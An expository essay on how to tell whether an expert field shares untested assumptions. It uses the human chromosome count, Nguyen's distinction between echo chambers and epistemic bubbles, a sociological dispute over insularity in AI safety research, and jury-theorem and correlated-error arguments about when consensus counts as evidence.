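# Echo chambers and epistemic diversity in expert communities: how to measure whether a field converges on shared assumptions

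## What it means for a field to share an assumption

Epistemic diversity is the degree to which a research field's knowledge claims, problems, objects, methods and approaches differ from one another. Researchers study it partly in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how knowledge depends on groups, and partly in the quantitative study of science, which works from records such as citations and published texts. In both disciplines, it is difficult to tell whether experts agree because the evidence leaves them little choice or because they learned from the same teachers, read the same papers and rely on a premise that nobody has tested. The difference matters because people who cannot check the evidence for themselves usually take agreement among experts as a reason for belief.

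### Two numbers for the human chromosomes

The history of human chromosome counts includes both kinds of agreement. Chromosomes are the thread-like bodies in a cell's nucleus that carry its genes, and early microscopists could hardly tell them apart. Before 1923, according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations, guesses at the human number ran from 8 to 64. In the early 1920s the zoologist T. S. Painter argued for 48. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, notes that Painter settled on 48 even though his best cells showed only 46, and that at least 40 studies confirmed the figure over the next 33 years. In 1952 Leo Sachs and T. C. Hsu each reported 48 again. Hsu used a new technique, a dilute solution that spread the chromosomes apart.

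The number changed four years later, when Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, found 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 lung cells from four human embryos. Ford and Hamerton (1956), in *The Chromosomes of Man*, soon confirmed 46 in cells that were dividing to form germ cells. They cited the earlier result but collected their own evidence.

Sachs and Hsu agreed on 48 human chromosomes in 1952, but two teams with separate evidence agreed on 46 in 1956. Sachs and Hsu had also looked at separate cells, but they started from a number that had been in textbooks for decades, and it probably shaped how they read unclear cells. Tjio and Levan thought one of Hsu's best photographs fitted 46 better than 48.

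Poor technique explains part of the error, since overlapping chromosomes are hard to count. But poor technique alone should have left the counts scattered, as they were before Painter. A shared technique might have pushed all the counts in one direction, but Hsu had a better technique and still got 48.

The two agreements are hard to tell apart from the papers alone. Each paper describes a tissue and a stain, reports a count and accounts for the cells that do not fit. Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, quote Painter on a cell with fifty visible elements. Painter thought the surplus came from chromosomes that had been sliced in two when the tissue was cut. Tjio and Levan similarly set aside cells with low counts as damaged, and suggested that the few counts of 47 or 48 came from stray chromosomes pressed into a group of 46. As Martin and Lynch point out, a cytologist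 always has to decide what counts as a chromosome and which cell it belongs to, and those decisions leave room for a count to match the expected number, whether 48 or 46.

Two facts favour the later count. Only four of the 265 cells had to be explained as exceptions, and Tjio and Levan, who had expected 48, wrote that they "were surprised" by the result.

Tjio and Levan also reported a previously unpublished study. In the spring of 1955, Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander had been studying liver cells from human embryos. They repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and stopped the work because they could not find all 48. Some evidence against 48 was already in print, since Tjio and Levan judged that many published photographs of human chromosomes fitted 46 better. But anyone who tallied the published counts would have missed the liver study.

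### What a field can converge on

An expert community is a set of people who work on related problems, have the training to judge one another's results, and publish and argue in the same places. A background assumption is a claim or standard that members rely on when they choose problems or read evidence, usually without stating or testing it. Consensus is the agreement of nearly all members of a field on a stated claim. The same claim can be both a background assumption and a point of consensus. Textbooks once stated the consensus that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and researchers relied on it as a background assumption when they had to decide whether a blur under the microscope was one chromosome or two. Other background assumptions never reach a textbook because nobody has had a reason to write them down.

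A field converges when the differences between its members shrink over time, and a claim of convergence is of little use unless it specifies which differences. Researchers can converge in at least five ways. They may come to work on the same topics, draw on the same sources (the literature they read and cite or the data they analyse), adopt the same methods, rely on the same assumptions, or reach the same conclusions. Any of these can change without the others. Between the 1920s and 1952, for example, the methods for counting human chromosomes changed a good deal while the conclusion stayed the same.

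Researchers studying the evolution of the female orgasm have shared an assumption while reaching different conclusions. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed the field's explanations in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she found a commitment to adaptationism, the practice of explaining a present-day trait by some advantage it gave to ancestors, in almost all of them. The researchers disagreed about what the advantage was, but nearly all assumed that there was one. A survey of their conclusions would have shown the disagreement but missed the shared assumption.

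Researchers can share a topic without sharing assumptions. In the mid-twentieth century, the chemists Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken both worked on the theory of how atoms bond into molecules, but they started from different premises and used different mathematical tools and vocabularies. Nye (2016) relates in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* that the two theories later turned out to be complementary.

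Even for conclusions alone, whether a field appears to agree depends on which part of it one examines. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, review a 1983 study by the sociologist Cole, who found consensus in the content of undergraduate textbooks. Cole also studied the research frontier, using evidence such as scientists' ratings of one another's new work and their citations, and found few differences there between "hard" and "soft" disciplines. Measures based on textbooks and on new papers could therefore give opposite results for the same field.

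### Why fields need shared assumptions, and what these hide

Not every shared assumption is a fault. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who popularised the word "paradigm", gave the best-known defence of them. A paradigm is a guiding set of theories, methods and questions that a field adopts from an earlier achievement, as physicists did from Newton's *Principia*.

In "The Essential Tension", a 1959 lecture at a conference on identifying scientific talent, Kuhn argued that ordinary research is a "highly convergent activity based firmly upon a settled consensus". Most participants equated creativity with divergent thinking, free of received opinion. Kuhn said that students absorb the consensus from textbooks and model solutions, and so learn which problems matter and how to attack them. Because researchers trained this way work out the accepted theory in ever finer detail, they eventually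 find results it cannot accommodate. When enough of these anomalies accumulate, scientists begin to question the theory itself. The title refers to the tension between the two roles a successful scientist has to fill, "traditionalist" and "iconoclast".

The chromosome case supports part of Kuhn's account. Tjio and Levan could be surprised by 46 only because they had a definite expectation of 48. Historians have been more critical of his claim that scientific change comes in sudden ruptures, which has held up less well than his account of tradition. Nye reports that detailed studies, especially of chemistry, have mostly found gradual change.

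Shared assumptions also save time. Researchers in a field that has settled its fundamentals don't have to argue for them in every publication. Evans and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s and 1990 in which disciplines that people rank as harder tended to have shorter dissertations and abstracts. But readers have no prompt to question assumptions that a paper leaves unstated. The sociologist Randall Collins, whom Evans and colleagues also discuss, argues that researchers in fast-moving sciences earn credit for new discoveries and very little for contesting old ones. If Collins is right, some of the agreement in such fields comes from a lack of interest in reopening old questions, and an error among the fundamentals can last a long time.

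Something like this seems to be why biologists kept accepting 48 as the number of human chromosomes. Martin and Lynch observe that 48 was good enough for a catalogue of species. The exact number began to matter in the 1950s, when medical geneticists started looking for diseases caused by abnormal chromosomes.

The philosopher Helen Longino has given the most general account of why shared assumptions hide error. Researchers describe their data in one set of terms (dark shapes on a slide) and their hypotheses in another (the number of chromosomes in the human species). Logic alone does not connect the two, so researchers rely on background assumptions, and the same data can support different hypotheses for people who assume different things. Evidence for these assumptions rests on further assumptions, and eventually on some for which no evidence is available. Longino argues that only criticism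 from other people, in the same community or another, can keep those from being mere preference. Somebody who shares an assumption is badly placed to notice it. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* therefore claims that communities whose members hold diverse background assumptions are better able to recognise and revise them.

Longino does not think that any disagreement will do. She sets four conditions for a community whose criticism works:

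- there are venues where critics can be heard;
- beliefs in the community shift over time in response to criticism;
- the standards of argument are public;
- intellectual authority is equal in a "tempered" sense, so that every perspective starts with a claim to be heard but can lose standing by refusing to answer critics.

Other philosophers, including Larry Laudan and Susan Haack, reject the starting point. They think individual scientists follow the evidence that seems best to them, and they regard cases where something else prevails as bad science.

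The chromosome case does not settle this dispute. Researchers who held the same assumption as everyone else exposed the error by making better preparations, which favours Laudan and Haack. But the liver researchers also had slides that showed 46 chromosomes and put them away, so good evidence was not enough until somebody was willing to accept that it contradicted the textbook. The number of chromosomes can be checked by counting, so Longino's argument applies with more force to commitments like adaptationism, which no single observation could overturn and which researchers who share them have little reason to raise.

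### Networks, chance and search

Most methods for studying convergence treat a field as a network of points joined by links. The points may be people, linked if they have written papers together, or they may be papers. In a citation network, each paper is a point, with an arrow to every paper it cites. Ford and Hamerton's paper has arrows to Painter's papers of 1921 and 1923 and to Tjio and Levan. Tjio and Levan's reference list is much shorter, with three works: one by Hsu, one by the geneticist C. D. Darlington, and an earlier paper by Levan. They don't cite Painter, and they call 48 "the expected number" without citing anyone for it. A citation network may therefore not show an assumption that a whole field takes for granted.

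Homophily is the tendency to form links with people like oneself more often than chance would produce. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 researchers trained in one school and 40 in another. If they chose collaborators at random, about 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of all collaborations would join two people from the same school. A same-school share of 52 per cent is therefore no sign of homophily, but a share of 80 per cent would need explaining.

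Overlap in references and vocabulary also needs to be compared with a chance baseline, because any two papers on one topic will overlap to some extent. It is hard to decide what that baseline should hold fixed. If it ignores topic, every specialised field will look closed.

To detect convergence, we can use these tools to ask in which of the five respects a field has grown more alike, and whether its members agree because they drew on independent sources or because they share a premise. The cause of convergence also matters, since members of an epistemic bubble never hear outside voices, whereas members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust them.

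A separate question is how much a field explores, meaning it tries untested options, and how much it exploits, meaning it uses the best option known so far. For an individual researcher, the most promising approach usually seems sensible. But if everyone chooses it, the field will never reach solutions that require a different one. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1993 that a researcher may reasonably take up a less promising approach after weighing its chance of success, the number of colleagues already working on each approach and the likely reward. In his account, such choices can keep some members of a community working on unorthodox approaches.

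Contact between researchers affects this balance. A field divided into groups that seldom talk may keep rival ideas alive for longer. The liver researchers, for example, might have trusted their count of 46 if they had known less about what others had counted. But outsiders may point out a mistake sooner when a field's own members cannot see it. Someone with no stake in 48 might have looked at the slides and asked why two chromosomes had to be missing. Whether division or outside contact does more for a field's search is the second question, and answering it requires models and experiments as well as measurement.

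## Echo chambers, epistemic bubbles and scientific training

An outsider can correct a field's mistake only if its members hear the criticism and give it some weight. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats not hearing criticism and giving it no weight as separate problems.

An epistemic bubble is a network with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Coverage means how much of the relevant testimony reaches the members. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics who follow opera, ballet and avant-garde art. Even if every professor were perfectly reliable, he could still miss important developments in rap, or his country's slide into fascism. The omission can be unintentional, since people often choose their contacts for friendship and then rely on them for information.

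Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber has three parts:

- members trust one another much more than they trust non-members;
- the gap exists because the community discredits non-members, for example as unreliable or dishonest, and raises the standing of its own members;
- people have to accept certain core beliefs to belong, and these include reasons for the gap in trust.

He adapted the definition from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh's constant attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners a reason to disbelieve other sources before hearing them. A community can also leave out some voices and discredit others at the same time.

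### Why exposure can backfire

Exposure to missing information can end an epistemic bubble because its members have no prior reason to reject that information. Members of an echo chamber already have a reason to reject outside views, and hearing those views can even strengthen it. Suppose a leader tells followers that outsiders will deny the group's central claim. When outsiders do, the followers learn nothing new about the claim, and the leader gains credit for a correct prediction. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential preemption.

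Suppose a researcher thinks a theory is 80 per cent likely to be true, and expects outside experts to reject it with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. If they reject it, the researcher should lower the 80 per cent to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 69 per cent. But if the researcher's teachers have said that these experts reject the theory out of jealousy, whether or not it is true, both probabilities become 0.9 and the figure stays at 80 per cent. If the teachers have said that the experts attack hardest when a theory is right, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.6, and a rejection raises the figure to about 86 per cent. The researcher's arithmetic is correct in all three cases, which fits Nguyen's remark that members of echo chambers are "surprisingly close to rational".

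The theory of backfire, in which contact with opposing views strengthens a belief, is better developed than the evidence for it. Nguyen cites Jamieson and Cappella's finding that the beliefs of Limbaugh's listeners could survive frequent contact with opposing views. This shows that beliefs can resist such contact, which is a weaker claim than that they grow stronger because of it. Experiments that expose people to their political opponents test the stronger claim more directly.

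If distrust is the cause, more facts will not help much until somebody repairs the trust. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a leader of American white nationalism. Black began to change his mind after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust.

### Telling the two apart in a research field

Nguyen believes he has seen echo chambers form around some academic sub-disciplines, but he does not name them. His definitions imply some signs of an echo chamber that an observer could look for.

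| What to observe | Epistemic bubble | Echo chamber |
|---|---|---|
| What members know of rival work | They cannot name it or state its argument | They can name it, and have a ready account of what is wrong with the people behind it |
| Citations | Rival work is absent | Rival work is absent, or appears mainly as a target |
| Response to an outsider's relevant result | Some members use it or dispute its details | Members explain it by the outsider's motives or incompetence |
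| Treatment of a member who changes sides | Colleagues still trust the person's other work | The person loses standing on every subject |

Missing citations can occur in both epistemic bubbles and echo chambers, so reference lists alone are not enough to tell them apart. An observer also has to see how members respond when they encounter the work they have not been citing.

A physics department that throws away letters about perpetual-motion machines is probably neither an epistemic bubble nor an echo chamber, even though it leaves out the letter writers, as a bubble does, and thinks little of them, as an echo chamber does. The physicists know the claim well and can explain that it fails because the machine would have to put out more energy than it takes in. They also distrust the claim itself. They would equally disbelieve a professor in the department who announced such a machine, and they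 might well listen to an amateur who reported a new comet. The department does risk throwing away a correct letter, but the writer of that letter could build the machine and show that it ran.

A school of thought that dismisses its critics as incompetent comes closer to an echo chamber. Critics do sometimes make elementary mistakes, which the school's members can point to. But if members treat acceptance of the school's doctrine as part of competence, no critic can count as competent, and every new objection seems to confirm that outsiders do not understand. One could test for this by showing members a critic's work on an unrelated question, with the name removed, and asking how good it is.

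Specialists who never read work from a neighbouring field are in an epistemic bubble only if that work bears on their own questions. Nobody can read everything, and Nguyen accepts that modern knowledge is divided into specialised fields whose members have to take one another's results on trust. But specialists cannot easily judge the relevance of work they have never read, and someone who has worked in both fields is better placed to judge it.

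The biologists who believed in 48 human chromosomes fit neither definition well. Those who studied liver cells had seen the contrary evidence themselves, and no one had to discredit an outsider to make them doubt it. A field can therefore share a false assumption without being an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber.

### Whether scientific training builds an echo chamber

Nguyen's definition also seems to fit communities that few people would want to call echo chambers, including the sciences. The argument has four premises:

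1. Scientists trust trained colleagues far more than they trust people without the training.
2. Training creates this gap, since it gives graduates credentials and teaches them to regard untrained people as unreliable on the subject.
3. Nobody completes the training without accepting the science's core beliefs, which include the belief that the training makes people reliable.
4. Any community with these features is an echo chamber.

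It follows that every science with a training requirement is an echo chamber. Carey and Ventham defend a very similar conclusion in *There is no fresh air* (2025). They find four features in philosophers' definitions of echo chambers: a social or epistemic group, a shared core belief, repetition of that belief, and manipulation of trust. A university chemistry department has all four. Its members share beliefs about the value of science and the basic rules of chemistry, and lectures and experiments reinforce them. If some students questioned those beliefs, their classmates might say the doubters had fallen for clickbait videos.

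Carey and Ventham find the same features among the customers of a corner shop, who would probably mock a man who said that money isn't real. They conclude that people with limited time and fallible reasoning need echo chambers, and that the concept doesn't pick out a distinctly bad structure.

Defenders of science can reply that scientists have earned the trust they receive. Nguyen writes that an echo chamber discredits outsiders "solely on the basis of their being outsiders". He follows the philosopher Philip Kitcher in explaining the basis for ordinary trust in science. People trust mechanical engineers because engineers make things that work. The engineers trust applied physicists, who trust theoretical physicists, so a layperson has some reason to trust all of them. If a community counts as an echo chamber only when its distrust of outsiders is undeserved, premise 4 is false. But Nguyen's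 formal definition contains no such condition. Members of an echo chamber also think their own experts have earned their trust, so the reply needs a check that doesn't depend on the members' opinion.

A successful prediction should raise trust in a field only if the outcome would have been less likely on rival views. A cult leader who predicts that outsiders will deny the doctrine will be right, but outsiders would also deny a false doctrine. People who have never studied chemistry can see that its products work. Other fields offer outsiders much less evidence of this kind. In earlier work, Nguyen used the term "cognitive island" for a domain in which no empirical method can establish who is an expert, and suggested morality and aesthetics as possible examples. The same training requirements could produce deserved trust in chemistry and something closer to an echo chamber in a field whose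 results no outsider can check.

Another reply, concerning premise 3, is that students have to learn the core beliefs but graduates may overturn them, as Tjio and Levan did with the human chromosome number. Their success shows that cytologists would accept correction from trained cytologists, but not that they would have accepted it from outsiders, who are the subject of the argument.

These replies seem strong enough to defend chemistry, but they rely on its track record, and the structure of its training would look much the same in a discipline that had none.

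Some philosophers accept that science may contain echo chambers but deny that this is a fault. Jennifer Lackey, whose view Carey and Ventham discuss, regards the structure of an echo chamber as neutral and judges it by the quality of the information that enters it. Nguyen similarly concedes that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been right to think that most people were corrupt and untrustworthy.

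Christopher Ranalli and Finlay Malcom object that echo chambers harm even members whose beliefs are true, because they cannot strengthen or diversify their reasons for those beliefs. According to Carey and Ventham, Meredith Sheeks takes a similar view in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2023), arguing that it is never rational to stay in a bubble, even one that tends to produce true beliefs. Ranalli and Malcom's objection matters in practice for a research field, because researchers who hold a correct theory but have never had to defend it may not notice when new evidence counts against it.

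### How the choice of measure affects the result

Few empirical studies have used Nguyen's definition. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 quantitative studies of social media and found that their results depended heavily on the method used. Of these studies, 69 supported the existence of echo chambers, 34 had mixed results and 25 found little or no support.

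Seventy-eight of the studies analysed records of online behaviour. Researchers typically used retweets, likes or friendships to map a network of users, ran an algorithm to find clusters with many internal links, and checked whether users in the same cluster had similar views. Studies using this approach, which measures homophily, usually found echo chambers. The 20 surveys mostly asked people about everything they read and watched, including television and newspapers, and tended to find that people encountered a variety of views. Both results can be true of the same person, who may retweet only political allies but watch the same evening news as everyone else.

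The methods even gave different results about who is at risk. In a survey by Dubois and colleagues, politically involved people were less likely to be in an echo chamber, whereas several studies of online records found that the most active users were more likely to be in one. Results also depend on which type of link is studied. A study of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter found separate communities in the network of their relations, but not in the network of who retweeted whom.

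Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both of the structures that Nguyen separates, and they note that his account is almost absent from the studies. Most of these studies measured links or exposure, so their results are mainly evidence about bubbles. Nguyen had already criticized media research for the same problem. He argued that data showing liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites count against bubbles but not against echo chambers, because people can visit a site and distrust everything on it.

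The review covers online media, so it gives no estimate of how common echo chambers are among scientists, but its lesson about method probably applies to them too. An analyst who looks for clusters in a field's citations is likely to find them, and one who asks researchers what they read may well hear that they read widely, but neither method measures whom the researchers trust.

### The dispute over AI safety research

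AI safety research, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has drawn the charge of insularity from outside and from within. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang made the outside case in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In the summary that Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, published for a talk by Ahmed, the thesis is that community building and knowledge production in the field reinforce each other. The evidence comes from four sites:

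- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers join the community;
- forecasts of how AI will develop;
- AI safety research itself;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined student who joins a university group, reads the books it recommends, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student would learn which problems matter from the same people who later judge the student's work. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed added that some computer science professors treated money from a fund linked to effective altruism like any other grant, without asking about the ideas behind it.

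Much of this would be true of any discipline. Physicists also have career advice, prizes and their own places to publish. AI safety seems more unusual in how few funders and social circles supported it in its early years.

Several people in AI safety have complained that the field is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article by Celia Ford, reports that the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said that they did not know how to write such papers, that they were too busy and nobody wanted to, and that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain an AI model by its internal parts) "misguided" and attributed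 that enthusiasm to the views of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Researchers in the older field of natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods.

Ford also describes close financial ties and friendships. The largest funder she discusses, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published her criticism.

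Readers who replied to Transformer thought much of this was out of date. One wrote that the field's training organisations now recruit outsiders deliberately, and that its research is done in companies, government institutes, universities and non-profits. Another said that most graduates of MATS, a large training programme, publish at a main conference, and pointed to close collaboration between the team behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, and proponents of the rival view that AI is a normal technology. Some doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. But a reader who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that the field spends too little time checking its assumptions. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* supports the defenders on funding, with data showing that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

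Most of the evidence for insularity concerns the omission of outside views. Krueger's respondents did not look outside their own circle, but nothing in their answers suggests that anyone had taught them to distrust outsiders. The finding that AI safety researchers seldom write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, also shows a lack of collaboration. The evidence therefore supports a partial epistemic bubble, which has probably weakened as new funders and recruits have arrived.

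The case for an echo chamber is much weaker. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective site for safety research, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. This creates a gap in trust, but the stated way to join is to do good work, with no requirement to accept a doctrine. One reader told Transformer that academia was "entirely captured and useless", which discredits outsiders, but a single comment cannot show what a community teaches. The field's critics can be dismissive too. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that the vision behind the field was "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong".

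Krueger published his criticisms on LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers gather, and remained a prominent voice in the field, which counts against an echo chamber. But he still shares the field's central concern, so the treatment of people who have given it up would be a better test. Émile Torres, for example, spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, before becoming one of its harshest critics. If former colleagues now reject Torres's arguments without reading them, that would be some evidence of an echo chamber, while detailed replies would be evidence against one.

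## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

People outside a field usually cannot tell whether it is an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber, but they can often see that its members agree. How strongly that agreement counts as evidence depends on how likely the members are to make the same mistake. Averaging the opinions of a hundred experts cancels most of their mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but if they all make the same mistake, the average is no more accurate than a single opinion.

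### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, and it has two premises:

- competence: each member has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half;
- independence: given the true answer, one member's mistake makes another member's mistake neither more nor less likely.

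If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of 11 and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the truth is their latest common cause, meaning the last thing that influences every voter. In courtrooms and on many expert panels, the latest common cause is instead a shared body of evidence.

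Suppose the available evidence points to the right answer with probability 0.9, and each expert interprets it correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A single expert is right 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, since an expert who misreads misleading evidence gets the right answer). The majority of a 101-member panel will almost certainly interpret the evidence correctly, so the panel is right about 90 per cent of the time. A panel of 10,001 does no better, because adding experts does not change the 10 per cent chance that the evidence is misleading.

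Deference to a leading figure can make the majority opinion of a group of experts less reliable. Suppose each expert would be right with probability 0.6 alone, but adopts the leader's opinion one time in five. When the leader is wrong, each expert's chance of being right falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, the majority of a very large group will almost certainly be wrong too.

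The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have examined whether a better definition of independence could rescue the theorem. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), they distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on what causes people's opinions, including the evidence they all perceive. Independence becomes more plausible if we hold fixed everything that influences all the experts, such as their data and training. But the competence premise, that each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, then becomes harder to defend. On a question where the shared evidence misleads, each expert is more likely to be wrong, and adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they call this a "fundamental tension" between the two premises.

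### How many independent experts a field is worth

Most experts are only partly independent of one another. We can describe their dependence with the correlation of their errors, r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the age of a rock layer. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average out to zero over many such questions, each has variance σ² (the average of the squared error), and any two have correlation r. The variance of the experts' average is then

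(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

In the square brackets, nσ² comes from the experts' individual errors, and n(n − 1)rσ² from the overlap between every pair of them. The average of m fully independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent sources, m, is the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as precise as the actual group's. For 100 experts with r = 0.2, m is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so a group with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 5 independent experts, however large it is. With r = 0.05, 100 experts are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the limit is 20.

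| Number of experts | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for errors with a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source "can decrease very rapidly".

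The formula also shows how much an outsider can add. If r is 0.2, a 101st expert from the same field raises the effective number by about 0.002. An equally reliable outsider whose errors are unrelated to the field's raises it by 1, from 4.8 to 5.8, if the outsider's opinion gets about 17 per cent of the total weight. A simple average would give it only 1 per cent and lose most of the benefit.

Real experts differ in reliability, and some pairs share more errors than others, so a single r is a simplification. Researchers can still summarise a collection of sources with an effective number, as climate scientists do with climate models. However, r is hard to estimate well enough, because even a small correlation has a large effect in a big field.

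### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

Philosophers have tried to give non-numerical criteria for when a consensus deserves trust. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that another expert's agreement adds weight only to the extent that this expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. So followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

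The philosopher Boaz Miller finds Goldman's account too hard on groups whose members talk to one another. He argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that experts who criticise each other's arguments and divide up the work often do better than isolated individuals, although their opinions are no longer independent. In the formula, discussion may raise r but also reduce each expert's error. If ten independent experts begin to talk and r rises to 0.2, their effective number falls from 10 to 3.6. Their average nevertheless becomes more precise if discussion cuts each expert's error variance by more than about 64 per cent.

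Miller argues that people who cannot check a claim themselves may infer that it is true from a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. The agreement could instead come from luck, from evidence or biases that mislead everyone, or from a decision to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists signed a report by the US National Academy of Sciences that concealed major disagreements about safe levels of radiation. According to a study by John Beatty that Miller cites, they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

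Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- social calibration: the parties use the same standards of evidence, the same formalism and the same basic description of what they are studying;
- apparent consilience of evidence: several kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it;
- social diversity: the people who agree differ in backgrounds and interests.

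All three conditions are matters of degree. A consensus that falls short of them may still be correct, but the agreement then gives an outsider no reason to believe the claim beyond the evidence itself.

The need for shared standards is clearest when parties agree only on wording. At a United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994, delegates adopted a consensus document that used terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning". By one account that Miller discusses, the parties could sign it because each could interpret those terms in its own way. But Miller does not require agreement about everything. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same mathematics, and he treats their consensus as covering the predictions they derive from it.

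Shared standards can also produce shared errors. The cytologists who counted 48 human chromosomes agreed on what a chromosome was and what made a count good, so they met this condition. Common training makes it easier to agree on what a claim means, but it probably also raises r, so Miller needs the other conditions.

Miller's requirement for several kinds of evidence grew out of a disagreement with Aviezer Tucker. Tucker argued that knowledge probably explains a consensus that is uncoerced, large, and spread across groups with no common interest or bias, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if many different biases led to the same conclusion. Miller's counterexample is the belief that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, which was dominant for about thirty years from the mid-1950s. Three separate influences favoured this theory over its rival, that bacteria were responsible.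 A respected scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from continuing treatment with antacids than they would have from one course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall, who infected himself with the bacteria in 1984, and Robin Warren later helped to overturn the acid theory.

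Miller adds that the coincidence need not include everyone. If each of 100 people has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6 per cent. But the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99 per cent, and most people would call that a consensus. He concludes that one should look at the evidence directly rather than assume that different groups must have used different evidence.

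Apparent consilience also has a weakness, because outsiders can judge only the evidence they see. In 1955, for example, they could not have known about the unpublished liver study that found 46 chromosomes.

Miller argues that social diversity is also necessary, using an imagined case in which experts agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies and chemical studies both support this consensus, and nothing seems wrong with either. Then tobacco companies turn out to have funded all the studies. The evidence still looks the same, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the experts' agreement.

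The history of science seems to supply a counterexample to this condition, since scientific communities that excluded women and most of the world's population still produced good theories. Miller replies that some of those consensuses may have been less secure than people thought. He cites work arguing that stereotypes led biologists to overlook the egg's active role in fertilisation. He offers less on physics and mathematics, where he mostly places the burden of proof on those who think diversity doesn't matter.

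Miller also compares diversity to a randomised trial, which controls for influences that nobody has thought of. The comparison is only partly right, because randomisation breaks the link between a treatment and unknown influences, while panel members who differ in visible ways may still have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Diversity helps most when people differ in something that affects their errors, as in the tobacco example.

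### Whether people notice a repeated source

Readers may not allow for the dependence between sources even when it is in plain view. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) cite a study of blogs that deny climate change, which found that more than 80 per cent relied on a single person's claims about polar bears. They ran five experiments, each with 240 American adults, to test whether readers give less weight to agreement that traces back to a single source.

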